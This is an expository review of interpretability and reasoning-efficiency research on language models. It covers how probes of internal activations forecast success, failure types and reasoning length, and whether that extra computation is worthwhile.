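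### What happens without the "value neurons"

Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Setting a random 1 per cent to zero left accuracy between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent. In layer 2, they also compared the value neurons with other unusual parts of the model that earlier research had identified as important. The most damaging of these, a few "rogue dimensions", lowered accuracy to 65.8 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent for the value neurons.

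The model clearly depends on information in these numbers, but it is much less clear that this information is an estimate of its own success. A model that lost only this estimate should still be able to do algebra, though it might stop too early or fail to check a doubtful step. An accuracy of 1.2 per cent looks more like general damage, which could happen if the same numbers also carry information about the problem. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary, and mention large activations and the stability of the probes as possible confounds.

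They also looked for "dopamine neurons", whose activation follows the temporal-difference error. In the February 2026 version of the paper, they selected 50 numbers per layer that were high when the model unexpectedly succeeded and low when it unexpectedly failed. One of these numbers peaked as the model found a key step and dipped as it made a mistake. This evidence is partly circular because they chose the numbers for showing this pattern, but the same number appeared again when they repeated the selection on other problems.

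In a better test, added in a later revision, Xu and colleagues used rollouts to estimate how much each paragraph changed the probability of success, then trained a probe to predict these changes. For changes larger than 0.3, the rank correlation averaged 0.28 across the layers of the seven-billion-parameter model. When they included changes as small as 0.1, the average fell to 0.15. So the activations contain some information about whether a step helped, but it is imprecise.

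Even a weak signal can help choose between steps. Three models each generated four candidates for the next paragraph, and the probe selected the one with the highest predicted temporal-difference error. Average accuracy on MATH problems was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random choice. Because all four candidates start from the same point, the selected one also has the highest predicted chance of leading to a correct final answer. This is closer to choosing a computation by its value than anything else in the paper, but the method always generates four candidates and doesn't estimate whether another paragraph is worth the extra computation.

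The names come from neuroscience. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which monkeys saw a light and then received juice. At first their dopamine cells responded to the juice. After training, the cells responded to the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. A temporal-difference error would follow the same pattern, because after training the forecast improves when the light appears. Newer evidence from brain circuits supports this account, although a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* says it does not "totally rule out" a rival explanation.

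The comparison with language models is limited. In the temporal-difference account, the error is a teaching signal that changes later predictions, but a language model's parameters don't change while it answers a question. The "neurons" are positions in an activation that the researchers selected using labelled data. Xu and colleagues say the names are analogies in computational role and don't establish a biological correspondence.

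### Three ways to fail

A forecast of final correctness doesn't distinguish between types of failure, but the best response depends on the cause. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used rollouts to divide wrong traces from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into three types. They started with 144,000 traces per model on hard mathematics problems. They generated 8 or 16 continuations from the start of each wrong trace and from roughly every second step after that, then counted how many continuations from each point reached the correct answer.

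The classification depends on the last point from which more than 10 per cent of continuations succeed. If there is no such point, the problem seems to be too hard for the model. If that point is the end of the trace, the attempt was a near miss, because redoing only the final part would sometimes give the correct answer. Otherwise, the attempt became unrecoverable partway through, and the next tested step counts as the fatal step. The table gives invented success rates for one trace of each type.

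| Type of failure | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| One fatal step (step 6) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Continuing to reason from the end of the trace would help little in the first two cases. Going back to step 4 could correct the second attempt, while the third needs only another try at the ending. Which further computation would help, if any, can therefore differ among three traces with the same wrong answer.

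The evidence for calling the first type "beyond the model" is limited, because each continuation could use only 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could use up to 16,000. Some problems may just need more tokens, as Bulut's experiment with token limits suggests.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning trace would end in a correct answer, labeling every step by whether the final answer was correct. The probe was a small transformer, far more flexible than a linear probe, with about 17 million parameters in the version for the larger of the two models tested. At the last step, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models and its calibration error was at most 0.024. A classifier using eleven features of the trace's text, such as how often the model checked its work or changed direction, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Before evaluating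 the probes, the researchers had decided that an advantage of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe uses information in the activations, and this probe's advantage was below that threshold for both models. Adding the probe's output to the text features did improve predictions, which suggests that the output contained some extra information.

The text classifier is a stronger baseline than one that is given only the question, because it is also given the attempt. If hesitant writing is a sign of failure, a probe may largely be detecting that style. Comparing attempts at the same problem is a further check, because the question is then the same for every attempt and can't explain the difference.

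The next table shows how often the probe missed each type of failure. A miss is a wrong trace that the probe gave at least a 0.5 probability of being correct.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| One fatal step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

A well-calibrated probe can miss this many failures because most traces are correct. Suppose a probe gives each of 100 traces a 0.8 probability of being correct, and 80 of them are. It is perfectly calibrated, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it misses all 20 failures. For the larger model, 17 per cent of traces were wrong, so few had a predicted probability below 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

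The difference between the types is more revealing, because it doesn't depend on the cutoff alone. For the larger model, a trace with a fatal step scored higher than a near miss 76 per cent of the time. A perfect forecast would score the near miss higher, since it still has some chance of ending correctly and a trace that has passed its fatal step has almost none. This may be because a model often continues fluently after a fatal mistake and writes a wrong answer that looks like a right one, while a near miss contains more signs of doubt. The difference remained after controls for trace length, problem difficulty, answer position and the success rate from the start or any later point, though for the smaller model it was below the minimum effect that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance.

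A low score is therefore weak evidence that another try at the ending would help. The miss rates imply that about 21 per cent of the wrong traces that the probe flags for the larger model are near misses, compared with 9 per cent of all wrong traces. In the other 79 per cent, continuing from the end would almost never succeed. So a calibrated forecast of the outcome may not show why an attempt is failing or whether another would succeed.

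Subhnil and colleagues recovered some of this information from the same activations by training a different probe on the success rates from their rollouts instead of on the final label of each wrong trace. For the larger model, this probe ranked near misses above traces with a fatal step about 60 per cent of the time. The two probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Another probe, trained only on attempts that were recoverable at some point, separated the two types with an AUROC of 0.91. This is promising for predicting whether another continuation would work, but the researchers did not compare the probe with a predictor that used only text.

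It was harder to tell whether an attempt failed because of a fatal step or because the problem was beyond the model's ability. For the larger model, a classifier using a sparse description of the model's internal features had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method without activations. The same kind of classifier scored 0.65 on ordinary activations. This approach needs a finished trace already known to be wrong, so it can help choose what to try next but can't detect a failure during the attempt.

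### Finding the fatal step

If a probe could find the fatal step, the model could go back to just before it instead of starting again. Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. The rule is based on fatal steps tending to come late, at a median of 70 to 75 per cent of the way through.

For the smaller model, this rule came within two steps of the fatal step 46.9 per cent of the time. A probe trained to find that step did so 46.3 per cent of the time on average, and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes gave an advantage of 2.6 points with one training method, but no clear advantage with another. The only probe tested on the larger model was trained to predict success rates, and it did worse than the rule, at 42.9 per cent compared with 50.3.

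The correctness probe also barely responded to the fatal step. In the larger model, its predicted probability was only 0.035 lower there than at other steps, and 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position. This may be partly because success rates were often already low before the fatal step. Still, anyone watching the probe for a sudden drop would probably miss the step at which the attempt became unrecoverable.

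These results don't rule out a better probe. The labels for the fatal step came from few rollouts, so they were often slightly misplaced. The researchers also made an error in storing the activations, so some activations came from up to 512 tokens earlier than intended. This could have weakened the correctness probe too, because in about half of the traces the activation meant for the last step came from an earlier step.

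### Detecting a bad attempt without rescuing it

Knowing that an attempt will probably fail is useful only if some available computation would improve the attempt. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested one such computation, in which a model paused during its reasoning and wrote a question about its partial solution. In most experiments, a second copy of the same model answered, and the first then rewrote the step.

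Their probe used activations from before and after the question to predict how often the final answer would be correct after this exchange. Its input didn't include the second copy's reply. The label is therefore final correctness after a specified computation. Estimating the gain from the exchange also requires final correctness without it, and the probe doesn't predict the difference between the two.

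The exchange took place if any of several possible questions had a predicted success rate of 0.6 or less. In one version, a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps also had to give the current step a low score. Together, the two signals identified bad attempts fairly well. Without the exchange, 51 per cent of the attempts they selected had a wrong majority answer, compared with 30 per cent when the probe alone selected them and 21 per cent when the researchers used the exchange on nearly every MATH problem.

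With both signals, the exchange raised accuracy on the selected attempts by only 0.22 percentage points. In the group results that Luo and colleagues report, accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points where the original majority answer was wrong and fell by 7.4 points where it was right. Some of both changes is probably chance, because they sorted attempts using the same small samples of answers that served as the baseline. The net change is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit. With the probe alone, accuracy fell by 1.31 points overall.

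Changing the signal itself may not improve accuracy either. Subhnil and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues (2026) steered two chat models along the direction of a correctness probe, and that this did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate.

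## How long the model will reason, and whether the length is worthwhile

The value of letting a model finish its reasoning depends partly on how many more tokens it will write. The router that chose between models by predicted success used one average cost for every question. A probe that predicts reasoning length could replace that average with an estimate for each question. The predicted length would also show how much reasoning is worthwhile for a question only if models wrote more where more reasoning helped more.

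### Predicting length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict how long a model would reason before it had written anything. They used QwQ-32B and four Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They trained the probes on nine tenths of the MATH problems and tested them on the rest.

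The probe's input is the activation at the last token of the prompt, a marker that opens the model's reasoning. At each layer, the fit minimises

$$\sum_i (K_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $K_i$ is the number of reasoning tokens on problem $i$. This is lasso regression, which differs from ridge regression in penalising the absolute size of the weights, so many of them become exactly zero. The correlation between predicted and actual length rose with depth and exceeded 0.8 in every model. In a later check on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, it was about 0.85.

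MATH ranges from easy exercises to hard competition problems, and these models write more on the harder ones. A probe that detected only difficulty would therefore predict length fairly well. Sheng and colleagues report no comparison with a predictor that uses only the question's text.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the question's length and word counts reduced the error to 50.5, and a linear probe reduced it to 42.3, so simple features of the text account for half of the probe's improvement over the median guess. No predictor could bring the error to zero, because the model's answers to the same question vary in length. When the model answered each question ten times, an answer differed from the median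 of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. These answers are far shorter than a typical reasoning trace, so the proportions may differ for reasoning models.

### A direction that changes the length

Sheng and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations that controls length. For each MATH difficulty level from 2 to 5, they subtracted the average activation on level 1 problems from the average on that level's problems:

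$$r_i = \mu_{\text{level } i} - \mu_{\text{level } 1}.$$

The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Computing each vector by subtracting the same average creates some similarity, but unrelated shifts of equal size would give only about 0.5. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models wrote.

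To steer the models, they averaged the four vectors and added a multiple of the average to the activations at every layer and token. The table shows some of their results for the Qwen models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on predicting what a program will output. Each cell gives the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy.

| Model and task | Steering −0.2 | No steering | Steering +0.2 |
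|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, science | 1,022; 5.7% | 6,998; 33.9% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| 14B, science | 886; 15.4% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,137; 50.2% |
| 32B, science | 266; 17.4% | 5,881; 55.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
| 1.5B, program output | 1,972; 26.3% | 4,682; 8.7% | 10,482; 0.8% |
| 7B, program output | 281; 61.9% | 1,626; 79.2% | 4,688; 80.9% |

Steering clearly affects length, although positive steering shortened the 14B model's traces on science questions. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because, with strong negative steering, all three models scored below the 25 per cent that guessing would give on GPQA's four-option questions. The steering probably did more than reduce thinking time, and perhaps also impaired the models' ability to give an answer in the right format.

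Moderate positive steering raised average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain on a single set was on the 2024 AIME, where the 14B model improved from 61.3 to 67.1 per cent, or 14 more correct answers in 240 attempts (eight at each of thirty problems). If Sheng and colleagues chose the steering strength using the same problems, the true gain is probably smaller.

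On program output, however, the smallest model's accuracy fell almost to zero as its traces more than doubled in length. Sheng and colleagues attribute the drop to long responses that stop following the instructions or get cut off. The reasoning added by the direction can therefore help or harm accuracy, depending on the setting.

The study traces part of the effect to a single token, the marker that ends the model's reasoning. At every step, the model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Positive steering lowered the marker's logit and negative steering raised it, and both changed it far more than they changed the logits of randomly chosen tokens. Even a small change can matter because the model could generate the marker at any step. If the chance of stopping at each token is a small constant $q$, the expected length is $1/q$,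 and lowering the marker's logit by 0.1 makes the trace about 10 per cent longer on average.

Sheng and colleagues then changed the marker's logit directly. Doubling it in the 7B model cut reasoning on MATH problems from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the final answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92 to 56 per cent. They conclude that the change in the logit is a result of planning rather than its cause. The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, since doubling a logit is much cruder than steering. A fairer test would add the same small amount to the logit as steering does.

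### Is it a plan?

A model plans its reasoning length if it estimates that length in advance and later uses the estimate to decide when to stop. The probes support only the claim that the model forms an estimate, and the steering experiment does not show that the model uses it. Sheng and colleagues steered every token of the trace, so they changed the model's processing throughout, not just an estimate formed at the start. Steering only the last token of the prompt would better test for a plan made in advance. The steering direction also comes from difficulty levels rather than lengths, so the model may represent difficulty and write more as a result, without representing length at all.

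Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because nothing in their results shows that the model uses the estimate. Steering along their probe's direction changed answer length too, but they didn't compare it with a random direction. They also trained a probe to predict how many tokens remain at each point in an answer. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", the prediction rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The rise may reflect a plan being revised, or it could simply mean that the probe gives a high weight to the word "Wait".

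Experiments on the first word of a trace are a stronger reason for doubt. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Nearly all of their traces begin with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer. The difference persists when the researchers force each opening on the same questions, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

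The first word could have this effect by changing the text that follows, which then leads to more or less reasoning. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of existing traces, replaced the first token, kept the other 199 and let the model continue. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419. On programming problems, the remaining reasoning became only 5 to 13 per cent shorter.

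They then compared the model's next-token probabilities after "First" and after "Okay", again with the rest of the text held fixed. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69 to 82 per cent of the total difference. Blocking attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions narrowed the gap in length by 51 to 96 per cent. Blocking it at every third position narrowed the gap less, though this affected more of the trace.

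These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed plan, since changing one nearly meaningless word would not remove two thirds of a planned computation. They also suggest another explanation for some of the probes' success. The model chooses its first word using the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning, so if "Okay" is more likely on some questions than on others, a probe could predict length partly by predicting that word. Repeating the probe experiment with a forced first word would show how much this matters. Until then, "forecast" is a better word than "plan", because the activations predict typical length but we don't know whether the model uses the prediction.

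### The most accurate length

A perfect forecast of a response's length would not show whether that length is right for the task. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, tried to measure the right length directly. They gave models ten kinds of task, such as tracking shuffled objects, and recorded how accuracy varied with response length. For each combination of model and task, accuracy peaked at some length, which they call the critical length, and was lower for shorter and longer responses.

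The tasks were ones that a deterministic finite automaton can solve. This is a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state as it reads each symbol. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can determine whether 00110 contains an even number of ones by reading its digits in turn. Adding steps or states can make such a task harder. Across eleven models, the critical length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps and only 0.23 with the number of states. The correlation with the number of states varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84.

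So the benefit of a longer response may depend on why a problem is hard. Problems with more steps seem to need more tokens, while having more states may make a problem harder without making long responses any more successful. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives another reason not to equate difficulty with the gain from reasoning. As Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about small puzzles, the solutions it tried became less accurate. On medium puzzles they became slightly more accurate, and on large ones nearly all of them were wrong throughout.

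The critical length is not necessarily the best length to aim for. Lee, Rush and Vafa let the models write freely, then compared short responses with long ones. A long response may be wrong because the extra tokens did harm, or it may be long because the model had already made a mistake. Discarding responses far from the predicted critical length raised accuracy, for example from 94.3 to 97.0 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. This shows that length helps to identify correct answers, but not that making the model write a response of that length would produce more of them.

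The critical length also doesn't account for the computation each token uses. If $P(L)$ is the accuracy that a length of $L$ tokens would produce and $\lambda$ is the gain in accuracy needed to justify one more token, the best length maximises $P(L) - \lambda L$. At the peak of $P$, one more token adds nothing to accuracy but still uses computation, so the best length is shorter. If accuracy is 0.90 at 2,000 tokens and peaks at 0.91 at 4,000, the last 2,000 tokens add 0.01. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, they would have to add at least 0.02 to be worthwhile.

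### Traces that imitate a search

In most tasks, nobody knows exactly how much computation a problem requires. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, got around this by using mazes. The A* algorithm finds the shortest path through a maze by repeatedly exploring the most promising square, and the number of operations it performs exactly measures how much work the maze takes. The researchers trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of A*'s operations followed by the solution.

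On new mazes from the same generator, the model solved 80 per cent, and the length of its traces visibly followed the length of A*'s traces. On mazes from other generators the relationship was loose, and for one type it disappeared. The model did worst on empty grids, which only required moving from the start to the goal. It solved 5 of 100, and on some of the easiest it reached its 32,000-token limit without finding a path.

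Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, rather than on how much computation it needs. Their results support this for their model, although they show the relationship only in scatter plots and give no correlations. It is less clear how far the conclusion applies to large language models, which train on far more varied text and usually solve easy problems. Their model fails on 95 per cent of empty grids, so it has not learned to solve them, and its trace lengths there are not misjudgements of the effort needed. The experiment shows that a close match between length and complexity on familiar problems, such as those in MATH, the usual test for length probes, can come from imitation and may not hold on unfamiliar ones.

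### Long successes and long failures

Another way to judge whether models spend tokens well is to compare attempts at the same problem, as Wang did with people and models on visual puzzles. Because puzzles that take people longer also tend to get longer traces, much as GPT-OSS-20B writes more on harder contest problems, Wang controlled for the puzzle by fitting

$$\log t = \alpha + \beta c + \beta_M\, c M + \text{agent} + \text{puzzle} + \varepsilon,$$

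where $t$ is the person's time or the model's token count, $c$ is 1 if the answer was correct, and $M$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The agent and puzzle terms absorb the fact that some agents are slower and some puzzles take longer. The coefficient $\beta_M$, the difference between models and people, was −0.66 log units, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since $e^{-0.66}$ is 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people.

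Separate fits for the two groups show that, on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones. This difference almost disappears in the raw figures because people fail more often on hard puzzles, which also take longer. Models' failed traces were about 26 per cent longer than their successful ones on the same puzzle, down from about twice as long without controlling for the puzzle.

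Part of the human pattern seems to come from people giving up. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Controlling for the number of edits halved the link between time and success. The models' failed traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length.

The results were similar for questions about everyday physical and social situations, with a difference of −0.41. But in a relational reasoning task, successful traces were longer than failed ones when Wang fitted the models separately, as they were for people. A joint fit still gave a difference of −0.97, but each model made only five to eight errors, so neither result is very reliable. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also wrote more when it was wrong on this task. The extra length of failed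 answers may therefore come less from deliberation than from how language models write when they are going wrong.

These data include only one output per model and puzzle, so they cannot show that any one model writes more when it is about to fail. Studies that sample several responses per problem provide this evidence for mathematics. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports ten responses per problem from two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest response to a question was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest.

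The greater length of failed traces does not show that the extra tokens were wasted. Suppose that every 1,000 tokens of reasoning give a model a 0.3 chance of solving a problem, and that it stops when it succeeds or after 5,000 tokens. Its successful traces will average about 2,300 tokens and its failed ones exactly 5,000. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, each further 1,000 tokens add 0.3 to the probability of success and carry a penalty of 0.01, so continuing was right even in the attempts that failed.

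In real traces, the chance of success probably falls as a failing attempt goes on. *Re²* (2026) cut wrong responses off at various points and had models continue from there. The more of the wrong response was kept, the less likely the model was to recover. This is better evidence against persistence than length alone, but it concerns traces already known to be wrong, and that information isn't available during an attempt.

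### Changing the length on purpose

Wang proposes testing this directly by giving the same model randomly assigned token budgets on the same problems and measuring how accuracy changes. The first-word experiments by Liu and colleagues come close to this test because they intervene to change length and record accuracy. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model when they replaced the first of 200 tokens. The last column is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in length.

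| Original opening | New opening | Problems | Remaining tokens | Accuracy | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" or "Alright" | "First" | GSM8K | 1,019 → 347 | 94.8% → 94.5% | 0.4 |
| "Okay" or "Alright" | "First" | MATH | 2,796 → 1,859 | 88.6% → 87.8% | 0.9 |
| "To" or "First" | "Okay" | MATH | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% | 10.0 |

At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the break-even point in the last column is 1.0, so the model's usual long traces were slightly too long on both sets of problems, although the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Its short traces on MATH were much too short. The last row is not fully comparable with the others because it leaves out short traces that ended within 200 tokens, which were probably on easier problems. A different first word may change how the model reasons as well as how long it reasons.

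In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) set thinking budgets by forcing the end-of-thinking marker after a fixed number of tokens. They report that the same seven-billion-parameter model needs only 256 tokens of thinking on GSM8K and MATH to reach 95 per cent of its normal accuracy.

This is much less convincing than it sounds. For MATH, the confidence interval for the necessary budget runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens, which is the whole range they tested. They measured the model's normal accuracy on MATH at 62.5 per cent, whereas Sheng and colleagues measured 92.2 per cent, so the set-up that produced the lower figure probably lost many correct answers. The model could also keep working after the marker, as it did when Sheng and colleagues doubled the marker's logit.

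### Dividing a budget between problems

A model that could estimate the value of its own computation should be able to divide a limited number of tokens sensibly between problems. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested this by asking 20 models for a written plan. The test didn't require access to activations, so it could include closed models from the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini families.

Each model first attempted every problem once, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then showed it about thirty of the problems together, with a budget of half the tokens that it had used on them. The model had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each. The researchers scored this plan against the recorded attempts, without running the model again:

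$$\eta = \frac{V - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of problems the plan would solve, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average number solved by attempting problems in a random order, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the most that someone who knew all the recorded results could solve. If a random order solves 6 problems and the oracle solves 10, a plan that solves 6.4 has an efficiency of 0.10.

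The lenient scoring rule treated the token allowances as advisory and counted the recorded number of tokens for each problem. Average efficiency was 0.10, so the models chose and ordered problems only slightly better than chance. The strict rule counted a problem as solved only if its allowance covered the recorded number of tokens, and the plan lost the whole allowance either way. Average efficiency fell to −0.60. The random order used for comparison never has to predict a token count, so the negative score does not mean that the models set allowances worse than chance would. The strict rule is also harsh, because it gives no credit for an allowance even one token too small, and the length of one recorded attempt is a noisy predictor of the length of the next.

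In a further comparison, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each model's choice and order of problems but gave every chosen problem an equal share of the budget. This closed 57 per cent of the gap between the two scoring rules, so the models' own allowances were worse than equal ones, which require no prediction. Poor judgement about which problems were solvable can't explain this failure, because efficiency under the strict rule was still negative in 66 of 71 cases when every problem was one that the model had already solved.

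This seems to conflict with the probes, which predict length quite well, but a probe trained on thousands of examples can extract information that a model doesn't use when it writes a plan. The two results also concern different models and problems. Applying length probes to the open models on the TRIAGE problems would show whether those models encode better token estimates than they report.

### A problem with no answer

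Length and value come apart most clearly on a problem that nobody can solve. Suppose a question asks how much change Tom gets from £5 after buying some pencils at 20p each, without mentioning how many he buys. A brief check that the number is missing is worthwhile. After that, further reasoning cannot find an answer, so the gain is zero and the value of continuing is

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[K],$$

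where $K$ is the number of tokens still to come. If the model is going to write another 8,000 tokens, the value at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ is −0.08, and for 16,000 it is −0.16. Among problems of this kind, a perfect predictor of remaining length would rank them in exactly the reverse order of value.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models' responses to questions with a missing premise are two to four times as long as their already overlong responses to well-defined ones. The models often identify the problem early but keep rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

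Al Nazi and Roy Dipta included unanswerable questions in some of their problem sets. Even when every question was unanswerable, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B allocated tokens to nearly all of them. In a larger test, ten models left out 26 per cent of the unanswerable questions when they planned without reasoning first, and 47 per cent when they reasoned first. These tests used the full budget rather than half of it, so the models had less reason to leave anything out.

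A problem can also be hopeless only for a particular model. When Oladri and colleagues let their model reason about 200 AIME problems, 87 attempts reached the limit of 10,000 tokens without finishing, and only ten of those gave a correct answer. These 87 attempts used the most computation for the least benefit, about 65 per cent of all the tokens, though some might have succeeded with a higher limit. Linear probes on activations from the first 300 tokens predicted which attempts would fail to finish only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value.

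Results from Sheng and colleagues' own probe also show that predicting the length of reasoning is different from estimating its value. They applied the probe to 100 ordinary questions and to versions altered by an attack that makes models reason for longer without changing their accuracy. The probe correctly predicted much longer reasoning for the altered versions.

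## Whether probes read the model or only the question

A probe that could only recognise hard questions would still predict fairly well how long a model will reason and whether it will succeed. A successful probe may therefore be detecting the model's estimate of its own chance of success, or only something that any good reader could infer from the question.

### The argument from difficulty

A question's difficulty alone can be enough to predict success if models tend to fail on the same questions and the text reveals how hard a question is. There is good evidence that models find many of the same questions difficult. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with seven to nine billion parameters. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. If their failures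 were unrelated, two models that each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly would be both right or both wrong on only 58 per cent. Models may differ more on problems of intermediate difficulty. Bulut sorted 89 such problems by how each of two small models fared, for example whether it solved the problem almost immediately or only with a larger token budget. The two models fell into the same category on only 42 of the problems.

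The words in a question can also reveal its difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave these to the models, and trained probes to predict whether the models would answer the full questions correctly. These probes kept 54 to 75 per cent of the advantage over chance of probes trained on the full questions on three sets of factual questions, and 76 per cent on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" is a sign of a harder problem. They did no better than chance on GSM1K, a set of primary school word problems, where nouns such as "savings account" don't reveal how complicated the calculation is.

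So a probe could succeed just by detecting difficulty. To check for this, researchers have compared probes with predictors built on other models and tested probes on several attempts at the same problem.

### Predicting another model's success

If a model has private information about its own chances of success, it should predict them better than another equally capable model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning language models to predict whether a given model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The table shows the AUROC of predictions made from the question alone.

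| Predictor | Success of Qwen2.5-72B | Success of Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. But Llama answers 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as either.

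The AUROCs are more informative, and they also show little sign of private information. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen, but it was slightly better at predicting Llama too. Averaging over both models cancels out differences in general ability and leaves self-prediction ahead by only about 0.01. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives advantages of 0.009 and 0.005. All three advantages are small enough to be due to chance, though they are also consistent with the small advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found when they compared two models trained on different text.

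General ability mattered much more when the predictors were also given the answer. Qwen then predicted whether Llama's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for Llama itself, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor on the results of eight models. Given only the question, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors each trained on one model's results. This suggests that some of the same questions are difficult for different models, although the joint predictor also had eight times as many training labels.

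Like the training that Kadavath and colleagues used, fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so these experiments are weaker evidence about frozen models.

### Testing where models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen models to predict a target model's success on a question. For each target model, they trained one probe on its own activations at the last token of the question, and others on the activations of different models given the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations predicted its own success on factual questions slightly better than other models' activations did, but they were often the best for predicting the other models' success too.

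This test could miss private information because Llama and Qwen usually succeed on the same questions. If Llama's activations encode whether Llama remembers a fact, a probe can use that information to predict whether Qwen will succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model succeeded and the other failed.

On these questions, a model's own activations were better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5 per cent, and no better on mathematics. The percentage measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the model's own activations close:

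$$\frac{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}}{1 - A_{\text{other}}},$$

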